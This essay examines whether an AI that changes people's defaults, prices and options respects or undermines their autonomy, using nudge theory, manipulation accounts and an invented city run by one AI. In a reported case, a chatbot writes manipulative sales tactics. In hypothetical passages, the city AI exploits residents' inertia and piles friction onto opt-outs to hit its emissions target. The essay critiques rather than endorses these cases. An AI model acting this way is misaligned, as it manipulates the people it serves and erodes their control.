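# Does an AI That Reshapes People's Circumstances Respect or Undermine Their Autonomy?

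## Changing people's circumstances instead of their choices

In moral and political philosophy, autonomy means governing one's life by one's own reasons and values, with real options to choose among. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law" and first referred to a city-state's power to make its own laws. According to Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, the modern idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who linked self-determination to reason and made it central to human dignity.

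Orders, threats and lies are familiar ways for one person to undermine another's autonomy. A powerful artificial intelligence (AI) could change how many people live without using any of these, by altering their circumstances: which options they have, how expensive or difficult each one is, what happens if they do nothing, which rules apply, and the physical and social surroundings in which they choose. People would still make their own choices. Philosophers disagree about whether such an AI would respect people's autonomy or undermine it, partly because they have different accounts of autonomy and partly because "changing people's circumstances" covers several different things.

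Engineers use the word more loosely and call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous because it runs without anyone at the controls. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, reserve human autonomy for something more demanding, which includes weighing reasons, pursuing what one takes to be valuable and refusing one's own irrational impulses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) also distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether a person's desires are her own, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them. The line is not sharp, and a person can be autonomous in general while failing at one thing, like a smoker who cannot stop.

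### What autonomy consists of

Most accounts of autonomy draw on four components. One is competence, the ability to reason and to act on one's reasoning. A competent person can understand a situation, make plans, keep some self-control and avoid systematic self-deception.

Authenticity concerns the values and desires a person reasons from. Harry Frankfurt proposed that a desire is truly someone's own when she also wants that desire to move her to act. A smoker's craving for a cigarette fails this test if she wishes she didn't have it. Critics replied that manipulation or oppression can shape that wish as easily as the craving, so each endorsement would need a further endorsement, without end. John Christman responds by looking at how the person came to have the desire, and at whether she would feel alienated from it if she thought it over critically. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the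 age of artificial intelligence*, applies this to AI, arguing that watching how users behave cannot settle whether a system manipulates them, and that someone has to find out whether they endorse their decisions after a chance to reflect.

Independence means that nobody else controls a person's choices. At a minimum, this rules out coercion and manipulation. Some theorists, including Marina Oshana and Natalie Stoljar, require more and would deny that a person is autonomous if she lives under someone else's authority, even if she chose that life freely and rationally. The usual objection is that this requirement builds a preferred way of life into the definition of autonomy.

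The last component is an adequate range of options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to stay alive. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, adds that nobody pushed or tricked him. The man's mind works well and no one controls him, but he is hardly leading his life on his own terms, because he has only trivial things to decide. If Wall is right, circumstances can take away autonomy without anyone interfering.

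Raz combined three conditions for autonomy. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, sorts them into one about the person (mental capacities), one about the context (enough significant options), and one about the person's relation to others (freedom from coercion and manipulation). Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, applies the same three to digital assistants and recommendation software, but widens the third, independence, to include freedom from domination. A person is dominated when they are subject to a power of interference that they do not control.

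Frankfurt's followers base autonomy on authenticity, while Bernard Berofsky bases it on competence, understood as a general capacity to respond to reasons, and does not require higher-order endorsement. Theorists can agree on every fact about a road closure and still disagree about whether it undermined a driver's autonomy. If the driver's desires were her own before the closure and have not changed, a strict follower of Frankfurt could say that it reduced her freedom but not her autonomy. A follower of Raz would ask which routes remain and how much the lost one mattered to her plans. Oshana or Stoljar would ask who had the power to close the road and what standing the driver had against them.

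AI policy is split in the same way. Prunkl compares official guidelines and finds that in some, like those of the European Commission's expert group, protecting autonomy means protecting people from coercion, deception and manipulation. Others stress people's power to decide things for themselves. The first kind of protection, such as a rule against manipulative advertising, does not help a passenger who cannot override a driverless car.

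Laitinen and Sahlgren try to combine the rival accounts in one model. It starts with a person's capacities for self-determination, which give other people duties to respect and support them. Self-respect and respect from others are also parts of autonomy on this model, the latter because people become self-governing partly by being treated as such. A person must also exercise these capacities, so someone who has them all but merely drifts, or defers blindly to authority, is not living autonomously. Finally, there are external resources, which can be material, economic, legal, cultural or informational. Laitinen and Sahlgren count these as preconditions of autonomy, like oxygen, rather than parts of it. Raz and Wall treat options as more central to autonomy. The man in the pit is equally badly off on either account, but the classification affects what one would accuse an AI of. Laitinen and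 Sahlgren call it a violation to breach a negative duty, such as the duty not to coerce, and neglect to fail to give positive support.

They also hold that present AI systems are not moral agents, and so have no duties and cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. A clock has no duty to tell the time either, but it ought to be such that people can read the time from it. In the same way, an AI system ought to be such that it does not do what would violate someone's autonomy if a person did it. The duties fall on designers, operators and legislators. The two philosophers leave open whether some future machine might be a moral agent.

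### An invented city

Consider an invented city whose council has put a single AI in charge of transport and energy. The AI makes five changes:

- (a) It puts every household on a green electricity tariff unless the household opts out.
- (b) It charges drivers for entering the centre.
- (c) It closes some streets to cars.
- (d) It adds a frequent tram.
- (e) It sets each resident's default from a prediction of what that resident will accept.

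The AI gives no speeches or instructions. It aims mostly for cleaner air and lower emissions, which benefit everyone, so it is not simply overriding people for their own good. Much of the philosophical literature concerns that narrower case, called paternalism. Schmidt and Engelen (2020), in *The ethics of nudging*, point out that many real interventions of this type serve other people or the environment instead.

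Changes (a) and (e) work by setting a default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. Under an opt-out rule, people are in unless they decline; under an opt-in rule, they are out unless they ask; and under active choice, there is no default, so they have to decide. Defaults are part of choice architecture, the design of the setting in which people choose. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without forbidding any option or changing costs much. In the standard example, an employer makes a decent pension plan the default, and any employee can refuse it by ticking a box. As Enoch (2023) describes the case in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, nobody can predict with much confidence what a particular employee will do, but the employer can be fairly sure that many more employees will save.

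Schmidt and Engelen don't count incentives like the congestion charge in (b) as nudges, because they change costs, but they think the same ethical questions apply to incentives that draw on behavioural research. A charge that only annoys a well-paid driver may keep a poor one out of the centre as surely as a barrier would. Laitinen and Sahlgren make the general point that people are in no position to decide whether to eat a food or read a book they cannot afford.

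Closing streets removes an option, but not every lost option matters. Laitinen and Sahlgren cite Charles Taylor's view that having to stop at a red light hardly affects a person's autonomy, whereas a restriction on religious practice affects it deeply. Wall's case of a family farmer falls between the two. The farmer has built his life around the farm, and when market pressure makes family farms impossible, he loses what Wall calls a vital option, one he needs to continue the life he has chosen. He can still pick another occupation, so a general list of freedoms would not show the loss. In the city, someone whose livelihood depends on driving through a closed street might be in the farmer's position, even if the neighbours notice only that the street is quieter.

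The tram in (d) adds an option, which is often easy to reconcile with respect for autonomy. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, cites a comparison with social models of disability, on which the built environment and technology help to make autonomous living possible. A tram could do that for a resident who cannot drive. But Wall argues that a new option can also set autonomy back, because some options entice people away from plans they would rather keep, and fast change can destroy older ways of living that people still depend on. If the tram drew so many passengers from an old bus route that the bus stopped running, people living along that route would lose an option.

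### Why a default differs from a constraint

A default works through psychology. According to Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, a feature of the environment gives someone an opportunity to use a rule of thumb they are disposed to decide by, the feature triggers that disposition, and the person acts on it. For defaults, the disposition is the common tendency to stay with the status quo. A charge, a closure or a tram instead changes the options themselves.

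The green default would barely affect a resident who reads every notice, compares every tariff and never puts anything off. She would take a minute to pick the tariff she prefers, and at most she might treat the default as a hint about what the city recommends. The charge would still cost her money, and the closed street would still be closed. So a default mainly affects people who are less attentive or more prone to delay than she is, which is nearly everyone, while a constraint affects her too.

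Two of Enoch's examples show how changing someone's circumstances can affect their autonomy. In the first, he is committed to a diet but weakens in front of a dessert, and his son takes it away. His life now fits his deeper commitments better, but the decision is no longer his. In the second, he keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon, and the owner of the cafeteria where he eats has moved the bacon away from eye level. He can still take it just as easily, so the decision remains his, and the owner is helping him keep to his own values. Enoch still finds something amiss in the second case, but it must be a different problem, because the owner, unlike the son, left all his options in place and influenced how he chose among them.

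Changing people's circumstances rather than their choices therefore does not guarantee that an AI respects their autonomy. For the street closures, the relevant questions are which options remain and for whom. The green tariff leaves the range of options intact, so any objection to it has to rest on competence, authenticity or independence. An argument that justifies one intervention may not apply to the other.

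Both differ from persuasion, which gives people reasons and leaves their situation as it was. The AI could have tried persuasion by writing to every household with the case for green electricity. Both also differ from command, in which someone tells people what to do, usually backed by authority or a penalty. Laitinen and Sahlgren, however, define coercion as taking away meaningful options, or making offers that people cannot refuse, without interfering with how they reason, so a street closure could coerce a driver even though nobody had given her an order. Manipulation, by contrast, does interfere with reasoning. Laitinen and Sahlgren also distinguish it from nudging, because a manipulator creates a new wish, whereas a nudge tips someone who was already disposed to go either way. They would allow a nudge only if whoever is responsible could openly declare it when asked and the person being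 nudged could accept it.

Wall doubts that it matters much who or what closed an option. A pandemic and a government can each force a traveller to cancel the same trip, and the traveller's range of options shrinks by the same amount. He thinks unjust interference does additional damage when it comes from someone close, such as a spouse or an employer, but that the additional damage is tiny when it comes from a large, impersonal state. People can plan around the state's restrictions as they plan around natural obstacles. An AI that sets a household's tariff, travel costs and routes day after day is impersonal but also closely involved in the household's life, so it is not obvious which of Wall's cases it resembles.

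### Small versions that already exist

Software was already doing some of this well before anyone proposed letting it run a city. In 2019, Danaher described how Amazon and Netflix ranked and filtered what their customers saw, and how Google Maps highlighted a preferred route so strongly that for some users it was the only real option. Health and car insurers offered better terms to customers who agreed to have their habits tracked, and Danaher warned that such an offer can become a threat once refusing it raises the premium. Employers also use algorithms to assign and supervise work.

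Danaher does not conclude that such tools are always bad for autonomy. A good filter helps a customer who might never choose a film if millions were listed in random order. Much depends on how the tool determines what the user wants. Danaher uses Michal Gal's distinction between tools that carry out a preference the user has stated and tools that predict the preference from data, often about other people. The first kind plainly supports autonomy, but it is much less clear that predictive tools do. Change (e) in the invented city also relies on prediction, and it has the further weakness of predicting what a resident will accept, which is not the same as what she wants. Laitinen and Sahlgren note that systems trained on clicks pick up immediate desires and miss people's wishes about their desires, so a gaming addict who is trying to stop gets recommendations for new games. Similarly, a system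 that sets defaults by predicted acceptance could treat a resident's inertia as consent.

If the predictions were perfect, every resident would get exactly what she would have picked. Wall considers a person in roughly this position, whose life matches his values although he has no say in it. Wall judges that this person still lacks something, because he cannot shape his life himself. Residents of the city could still opt out, so they would keep more control than Wall's character has, though how much more depends on whether they ever opt out.

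Laitinen and Sahlgren trace most conflicts between AI and autonomy to features that designers could change, such as hidden functioning or poor privacy. In *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, they deny that the two necessarily conflict. But they were thinking mainly of recommenders and digital assistants, and they endorse Danaher's reminder that nobody is legally or morally compelled to use an AI assistant. Residents of the invented city cannot uninstall the AI that runs their streets, and although better design could make it more open, it would not settle who controls it.

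### Five views

Defenders of nudging such as Sunstein hold that steering people respects their autonomy as long as they can easily choose otherwise. Critics reply that steering people through defaults can be manipulative even when every option remains. One view of friendly superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans and well disposed toward them, is that it may set general rules for everyone but should not steer individual lives. Republican political theorists, most notably Philip Pettit, hold that people who live under a power they cannot check are unfree, however kindly it treats them. Theorists of structural domination argue that institutions, norms and markets can dominate people even when no identifiable person or group does. An AI might therefore free people or dominate them further by reshaping these structures.

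## The view that autonomy is respected while options stay open

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a law professor, call their position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalistic because it steers people towards their own good, and libertarian because they remain free to choose otherwise. Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* compares nudges to a GPS device, which suggests a route to a driver who has already picked the destination and can ignore the suggestion. His *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) calls this approach "means paternalism". "Ends paternalism" would also correct the driver's choice of destination.

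The green tariff fits this view best of the five changes in the invented city, because a household that dislikes it can leave it in a minute. The same reasoning about freedom applies even though the tariff is not purely paternalistic.

### The case for steering

Some choice architecture is unavoidable. Every website has a design that influences what visitors do. When a family moves into a flat, it needs electricity before anyone has compared tariffs, so some tariff has to apply. If nobody thinks about which one, it may be the one that earns the supplier most.

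People also make familiar mistakes, such as putting things off, overlooking relevant facts and expecting things to go better than they do. Many show present bias, giving immediate gains and losses far more weight than later ones. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues of how car buyers responded when a misstated fuel-economy rating was corrected. The buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. Sunstein also acknowledges contrary research. Car buyers respond to changes in petrol prices, and they did not choose different cars when researchers carefully informed them about fuel economy, which suggests that they may have known what they were doing.

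A nudge that is easy to refuse protects people from the planner's mistakes as well as from the planner's values, and this is a large part of its appeal. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off as judged by themselves, and they assume that anyone who rejects a nudge may have a good reason. Suppose a green electricity tariff is the default, but it is expensive for a household with old electric heaters. That household can opt out in a minute, whereas a mandate would cost it money every winter.

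Finally, a good default frees attention for things people care about more. Sunstein distinguishes first-order agency, which is making choices, from second-order agency, which is choosing whether to make them. A resident looking after a sick parent may not want to study electricity tariffs. Making her choose would override that preference, and Sunstein thinks respecting it is not paternalistic.

### Choice engines

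A single nudge for everyone can fail to help the people it was meant for. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) reports that calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show the same pattern, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Automatic enrolment can also fail in this way, because some people would have joined anyway and some who would be better off outside never get round to leaving. A nudge can therefore help on average and still harm many people.

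Sunstein's remedy is a choice engine, a tool that uses information about a person and her preferences to recommend what she should choose. Someone shopping for a laptop might ask for one that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge. The engine might return a shortlist, rank the options as good, better and best, or set a default. It does not have to use AI, but AI makes it much easier to tailor the advice to each person.

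Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. Some just present a menu. A moderately paternalistic engine puts obstacles in front of options it rates badly, such as requiring extra clicks or asking whether the customer is sure. A highly paternalistic one forbids those options or makes them extremely hard to get. Sunstein also imagines a simple version and a detailed version of the same engine. AI would predict how much explanation each person would want if she were well informed and free of bias, and assign her to the matching version by default.

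In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that such engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people avoid mistakes. He holds that freedom of choice remains important because people care about different things, and personalisation is supposed to respect those differences better than a uniform rule could.

### Buying a fridge

Suppose a resident of the city needs a fridge and finds two of the same size. One costs $500 and uses $150 of electricity a year, and the other costs $800 and uses $80. The more expensive fridge costs $300 more today and saves $70 a year, or $700 over ten years. If she discounts future money at 4 per cent a year, those savings are worth about $568 now, so the more expensive fridge would leave her about $268 better off.

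If she weighs electricity the way Gillingham's car buyers weighed fuel, the savings will seem to her to be worth between $91 and $221, which is less than $300, so she buys the cheap fridge. The $268 she loses is an internality, a cost that a person imposes on her future self, whereas an externality falls on other people.

A choice engine could ask a shopper how long she expects to keep a fridge and show each model's ten-year total cost beside its price. It could then label the more expensive model "best for you" while still letting her buy the cheaper one.

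Her neighbour rents his flat, expects to move in three years and would leave the fridge behind. His savings would be worth only about $194, so the more expensive model would leave him $106 worse off. An efficiency standard that took the cheap model off the market would help her and hurt him, but a choice engine could give them different advice. Sunstein thinks this tailoring is the main thing AI adds to nudging.

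Suppose the more expensive fridge avoids 1.5 tons of carbon dioxide over its life. At Sunstein's illustrative figure of $100 of damage per ton, that prevents $150 of damage, which is more than the neighbour would lose by buying it. An engine that counted emissions would therefore recommend that fridge, even though the cheaper one is better for him. Sunstein suggests that an engine could show its rankings both with and without externalities. Otherwise the neighbour might think the recommended fridge was the best one for him.

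All this assumes that the resident made a mistake. She may have understood the running costs and needed the $300 for this month's rent. Her purchase would look the same either way, so an engine could wrongly attribute it to present bias.

### Do choosers know best?

John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek would have expected outsiders to make this kind of error. In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, a rule now called the Harm Principle. One of his main reasons was that ordinary people know far more about their own lives than outsiders, who have to rely on general presumptions. Hayek similarly argued that much of the knowledge economic planners would need concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as the resident's rent, and is scattered among millions of people.

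Sunstein replies that knowing what one wants is different from knowing how to get it. The resident is the authority on how much she values spare cash, but she may have no idea what a fridge costs to run. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* therefore recommends that regulators presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives only if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. Regulators could sometimes override even these choices if the choices would make people's lives much worse.

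How could an outsider find out what someone would choose without the mistakes? Sunstein (2021), in *Hayekian behavioral economics*, proposes looking at real choices made under good conditions. A planner would ask what people choose when:

- irrelevant details of presentation do not sway them
- they have the relevant information
- they choose actively, so that inertia does not decide for them
- they are free of biases such as present bias
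- they attend to all the important features of the options

For fridges, the planner could study buyers who had seen the ten-year totals and had time to think. If nearly all of them bought the efficient model, that would be some evidence that other buyers were making a mistake. A capable AI could narrow the comparison to informed buyers who resembled this resident, including in how much money they had to spare.

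Other economists were not persuaded. Rizzo and Whitman argue in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* that the planner still lacks the necessary knowledge. In *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics?*, Sugden (2023) questions whether the method deserves Hayek's name, since it replaces people's actual choices with hypothetical ones and might support compulsory fuel-economy standards. Sunstein replied in *Come on, man! On errors, choice, and Hayekian behavioral economics* that the Hayekian approach was not his view and that he would not give individual choices "decisive authority".

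If people should choose for themselves only because they know best, the case for letting them choose weakens as an AI learns more about them. Hayek accepted the extreme version of this, writing that if there were omniscient men, "there would be little case for liberty". Sunstein disagrees, and *Liberal AI* appeals to autonomy and dignity as well as to knowledge. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Sunstein quotes, describes this kind of dignity as a person's awareness of "her own worth as a chooser". A person could keep that dignity even if an AI knew better than she did. But someone who takes it seriously may also object to steering people, as Waldron does, even when it is in their interest.

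### Dangers that Sunstein concedes

Choice engines might be crude. One that relied on age and income would repeat the mistakes of uniform nudges while appearing personal. They might also be biased, and Sunstein cites evidence that large language models show some of the same biases as humans.

The most serious danger is that an engine's designers want something other than the user's good. An employer's system could enrol workers in pension plans with high fees. In 2024, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it produced ten tactics, with remarks about ethics at the beginning and end. One tactic was to show customers even more expensive cars first so that the target car would seem reasonably priced. An engine that knew each customer's weaknesses could choose the tactic most likely to work on them.

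Sunstein wants consumer protection law to deal with this, which could include restricting hidden fees and banning options that are clearly worse than another on the same menu. In *Liberal AI* he adds that illiberal AI is already "in place". His claim is therefore conditional, because a choice engine that could respect autonomy when well regulated might not do so without regulation.

### Does an unavoidable default justify a chosen one?

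One argument for choosing a good default is that some default will influence people anyway. This is a fair answer to someone who objects to all defaults, but it does not show that any particular default is acceptable. Similarly, every country with an income tax needs some rate, but that does not justify whatever rate the finance minister prefers.

The city's AI could keep each household on its old tariff, or choose the cheapest tariff, the greenest, or the one most households pick when asked. All four rules influence people, so the fact that some influence is unavoidable is no reason to prefer one over another. To justify the green tariff, the AI or the council has to explain why lower emissions should count for more than lower bills or residents' stated preferences.

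The city could also use active choice and ask every household which tariff it wants. That would remove most of the steering, but some households would never reply and would still need a default tariff. It would also burden people who would rather not choose. One compromise would be to add a "decide for me" option to the form, so that residents who want the AI's help can ask for it, and keep a default for those who never send the form back.

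The argument that defaults are inevitable is an even weaker defence of change (e), the personalised defaults. The city needs some default, but it does not need a different one for each resident, or the data to predict what each will accept. Change (e) also falls short of Sunstein's own standard of what a person would choose if informed and free of bias.

AI strengthens part of the inevitability argument. A council that inherited an old default without knowing its effects could plausibly say it had not steered anyone. Once a system can predict how many households would stay on each tariff, keeping the old default is also a decision with foreseeable effects. Critics of nudging would still distinguish foreseeing an influence from intending it, and some consider intended influence manipulative.

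### Is a system that is nearly always right still easy to refuse?

The default on a pension form is a rough guess about what suits thousands of employees, and any one of them may know something about her own situation that makes another plan better. But she has less reason to trust her own judgement over a very accurate AI's.

Suppose one of two tariffs suits a resident better. The AI picks the better one 98 times in 100, she picks it 80 times in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 21 times in 100, and she will be right in about one in thirteen of those disagreements. Opting out still takes only a click, but it would usually be a mistake, and she would seldom do it if she knew these figures.

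Deferring to the AI need not reduce her autonomy. People who follow their doctors' advice still govern their own lives, and a resident who defers because she has good evidence that the AI is reliable is responding to reasons, as Berofsky's account requires. The figure of 98 per cent also makes sense only where there is a fact about which option suits her better. If the choice depends on which of two things she cares about more, she may have to settle that herself before there is a right answer.

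Brendan McCord, in Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, thinks that constant deference would do more damage than this view allows. He points to Mill's second argument for liberty, that people develop judgement only by using it. Someone who accepts a choice engine's advice on every important decision for ten years keeps all her options but gets no practice at weighing them. She could still opt out, but she might no longer be able to tell when she should. As her judgement gets worse, deferring becomes more sensible, so she practises even less. If the engine's owner later began to exploit her, she would find it hard to notice.

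McCord also asks who decides what counts as a bias. In the fridge example, the engine has to classify the resident's choice as either impatience or a reasonable response to a tight month. If it misclassifies the choice and she follows its advice, her next choices will partly reflect that advice, and the engine will learn from them. Eventually its recommendations may match her preferences because it has shaped those preferences. Her agreement would then be poor evidence that the engine had understood her. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) makes a related point, describing the philosophy of nudging as an early sign of the temptation to be ruled by technology, which AI is making stronger.

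As evidence, Cosmos Institute's essay cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice assignments but 17 per cent lower on exams they took without it. But students are meant to learn the skills an exam tests, while few people want to become good at comparing fridges. McCord imagines choice engines spreading to decisions about careers or medical treatment, where the finding is more worrying, although schoolwork is only a rough guide to how people would lose judgement about their own lives.

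Sunstein can answer that people are entitled to delegate, as his idea of second-order agency implies. This answer works well for someone who has decided to let an AI handle her bills and can take the job back. It works less well for residents of the city, who delegate by default rather than by choice and may never have a reason to reconsider if the AI is nearly always right.

### Bans and charges

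Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, divides the debate about human error into three camps. Coercive paternalists think findings about human error greatly strengthen the case for mandates and bans. Libertarian paternalists think the findings support nudges. Antipaternalists think the findings justify at most "boosts", which improve people's ability to choose, for example by teaching financial or statistical literacy.

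Sunstein thinks bans look better for people's welfare when nearly everyone makes the same mistake, and nudges often look better when people differ. If people differ but are already well informed and unbiased, he thinks there is a strong case for leaving them alone.

The philosopher Sarah Conly, a prominent coercive paternalist, argues in *Against Autonomy* that people's choices often defeat their own goals, and that government could often serve those goals better by preventing such choices. Antipaternalists reply that an apparent mistake may reflect an unusual preference, that officials lack knowledge and may have bad motives, and that people have a right to make mistakes and can learn from them.

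The camps might agree about the city's congestion charge more than one would expect, even though they disagree about protecting people from themselves. The AI charges drivers mainly because their exhaust harms others, and even Mill's Harm Principle allows intervention for that reason. A coercive paternalist would want the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, and could also count the health of drivers who started walking. If the total benefit were large enough, she could support banning cars from the whole centre.

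A libertarian paternalist would not rely on nudges here, since Sunstein says they are not enough for externalities. For pollution, he generally prefers taxes to mandates, and he cites an estimate that a fuel-economy standard is at least six times less cost-effective than a fuel tax at reducing petrol use. He would therefore probably prefer the charge to the street closures, unless the closures achieved something a charge could not, such as a street where children can play. But he thinks fuel-economy standards might do more good overall than a carbon tax if drivers neglect their own future savings.

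Antipaternalists could accept a charge that matched the harm. Hayek allowed bans on certain poisonous substances and recognised that prices do not deal with factory smoke. But antipaternalists would reject any extra amount added for the drivers' own good, and would want to know how the AI had measured the harm and who gained from the policy. They would apply the same test to the closures. They would probably want the city to teach residents how to compare tariffs rather than make green electricity the default.

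They would also worry that defaults lead to stricter measures. An essay in the online forum Cato Unbound describes a progression from simple defaults to defaults that people can escape only through a cumbersome legal procedure, and then to taxes on unhealthy food and outright bans. Sunstein's position has moved some way in this direction. In a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, written while he was at the University of Chicago, he said of New York's ban on trans fats in restaurants that "libertarian paternalists would disapprove of any such ban". In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he says that nudgers might support bans if the evidence is very strong, and gives the health effects of trans fats as an example. That may be a sensible response to evidence, but it also means that the commitment to open options has exceptions, and that whoever judges the evidence decides when they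 apply.

In the city, the AI might be that judge. If the council assessed the AI only on emissions and too many households left the green tariff, the AI could add a form to the opt-out, then a waiting period, then a fee. Each step would be small, and households could technically still leave. To keep the tariff within what libertarian paternalism allows, the council would have to limit how much effort and money an opt-out can require, and prevent the AI from changing that limit.

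## The view that steering through defaults can be manipulation

Suppose the council sets that limit, so that every household can leave the green tariff in a minute. Some philosophers would still object, because they care about how people come to choose, not just what options they have. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made this argument in *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. By autonomy, Hausman and Welch mean the control people have over their own evaluations and deliberation, which is narrower than Raz's idea because it leaves out the range of options. If a default works by pushing an employee instead of giving her reasons, her choice partly reflects the designer's tactics.

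Hausman (2018), in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, compares two employers. One sets up a voluntary pension plan, trains her staff to evaluate the alternatives and then requires them to choose. The other decides how much of their salary her employees ought to save, and sets the default so that most of them will save it. Both mean well and leave the options open, but only the second is trying to control what her employees choose. Hausman thinks that if she congratulates herself when they end up in the plans she had in mind, she is celebrating her power over them.

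Hausman and Welch also suggest that shaping people's choices can be worse than openly restricting them. A driver who resents the seat-belt law still decides to buckle up, even if the law has left her with worse alternatives. If subliminal messages worked and a government flashed "Brush your teeth!" during popular television programmes, a viewer who reached for his toothbrush would not have decided to in that sense. In a passage that Gingerich (2015) quotes, they say that nudges threaten liberty as much as overt coercion does, to the extent that nudges are attempts to undermine people's control over their own deliberation. In the city, this could make the green default worse than a street closure. The closure is more heavy-handed, but a driver at a barrier knows what stopped her and can complain about it.

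They accept some nudges. A cooling-off period counteracts a weakness without pushing anyone towards a particular option, and any shaping that is unavoidable must be permissible. They also ask whether a nudge distorts people's reasoning more than their surroundings would have done anyway. The subliminal message does, but a cafeteria display may not, because some customers will respond to the position of the dishes however the manager arranges them. The green default resembles the cafeteria, since inertia also kept households on their old tariff.

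Even when some influence is unavoidable, Hausman and Welch think that deliberate shaping imposes one agent's will on another, while accidental influence does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates the difference with a packed underground train. A passenger cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to deliberately bump someone competing with him for a job out of the door just as it closes.

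### What makes an influence manipulative

Critics often express this objection by calling nudges manipulative. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the answer affects how the city's common default (a) compares with its personalised default (e). Suppose that under (e) there are several green tariffs, the cleaner ones cost more, and the AI gives each household the cleanest one it predicts the household will put up with. A resident who checks every bill gets a tariff that costs $2 a month more than her old one. Her neighbour, who never opens his post, gets one that costs $15 a month more than his.

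One idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The toothbrushing message is among the purest cases, because it produces behaviour without any deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this definition is too strict, because the victim of a guilt trip usually thinks about what to do before giving in. A looser definition, covering every non-rational influence, would count a job applicant who dresses smartly for an interview as a manipulator. On the strict definition, the common default bypasses the reasoning of residents who never notice it, but not of those who read the letter and leave the default in place. The old tariff bypassed the same people's reasoning, so this account does not explain what is wrong with the common default. It counts more heavily against the personalised default, because the AI charges most where it expects no deliberation.

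Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The city could be open about the common default by printing on every bill that green is the default, why the council chose it and how to opt out. Being open about the personalised default is harder. The neighbour may know that an AI picked his tariff but not that he pays $15 because he ignores his post.

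However, being open about an influence may not keep it from being manipulative. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither the pressure nor the aim, yet people commonly consider nagging manipulative. If they are right, a city could announce everything it was doing and still manipulate its residents.

Robert Noggle and Anne Barnhill focus instead on how manipulation affects a person's state of mind. In a 1996 paper, Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone fall short of ideals such as having true beliefs, paying attention to what matters for the choice, and feeling emotions that fit the situation. Barnhill adds that the person typically falls short in ways that are against their own interest. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the view that manipulation is a kind of trickery as the most influential account, but rejects it.

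On this account, the common default could be manipulative if the AI relied on residents assuming it was the cheapest deal. A line on the bill saying the tariff costs more and cuts emissions would correct that assumption for anyone who read it. It would do little for the neighbour, because the AI sets his price by how inattentive he is. He pays $156 a year more than the woman next door for cleaner electricity that neither of them asked for, so Barnhill's condition seems to apply as well.

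Noggle's definition is hard to apply to an AI because it depends on what the influencer is trying to do, and the AI may not be trying to give anyone a false belief. Michael Klenk's account may fit better. He thinks manipulators are negligent because they do not care whether their method reveals reasons to the person they influence. An AI that maximises acceptance counts a resident who was convinced and a resident who never noticed the default as equal successes. Klenk's account still requires a certain mindset, so anyone who doubts that the AI has one would have to accuse the people who gave it that objective of manipulation instead.

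Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation can be strictly defined and treats it as a matter of degree. Features that count towards it include exploiting someone's psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency and unwanted effects. The common default relies on inertia but can be transparent, whereas the personalised default has all three features. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, because much of what people do to smooth over awkward social situations would count as manipulation. Someone who accepts his view could therefore call the personalised default manipulative, but would need a further argument to show that it was wrong.

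### How defenders of nudging reply

In *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, Sunstein (2015) replies that nudges leave people's agency intact. He has also pointed out that many nudges are educational. Schmidt and Engelen give the examples of traffic-light labels on food and alarms for unfastened seat belts, which draw attention to something relevant that people can then think about.

Hausman thinks that pointing to educational nudges evades the question. He lists eleven ways of influencing people without coercing them, from informing and educating to deceiving and brainwashing. He reserves the word "nudging" for changing the circumstances of a choice to neutralise or exploit flaws in reasoning, and he includes defaults in that category. Informing people is harmless, but it doesn't follow that exploiting their inertia is too. A letter comparing the annual cost of each tariff would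 inform the residents who read it, but automatic enrolment would still affect those who didn't.

Another reply is that a default can help people do what they already want. If a resident has meant to switch to green electricity for years but never got round to it, a green default carries out her own plan, and removing it would not make her more autonomous. Even plainly manipulative tactics can sometimes support autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Someone who manipulates her into staying away helps her keep to her decision, although an honest way of helping would have been better.

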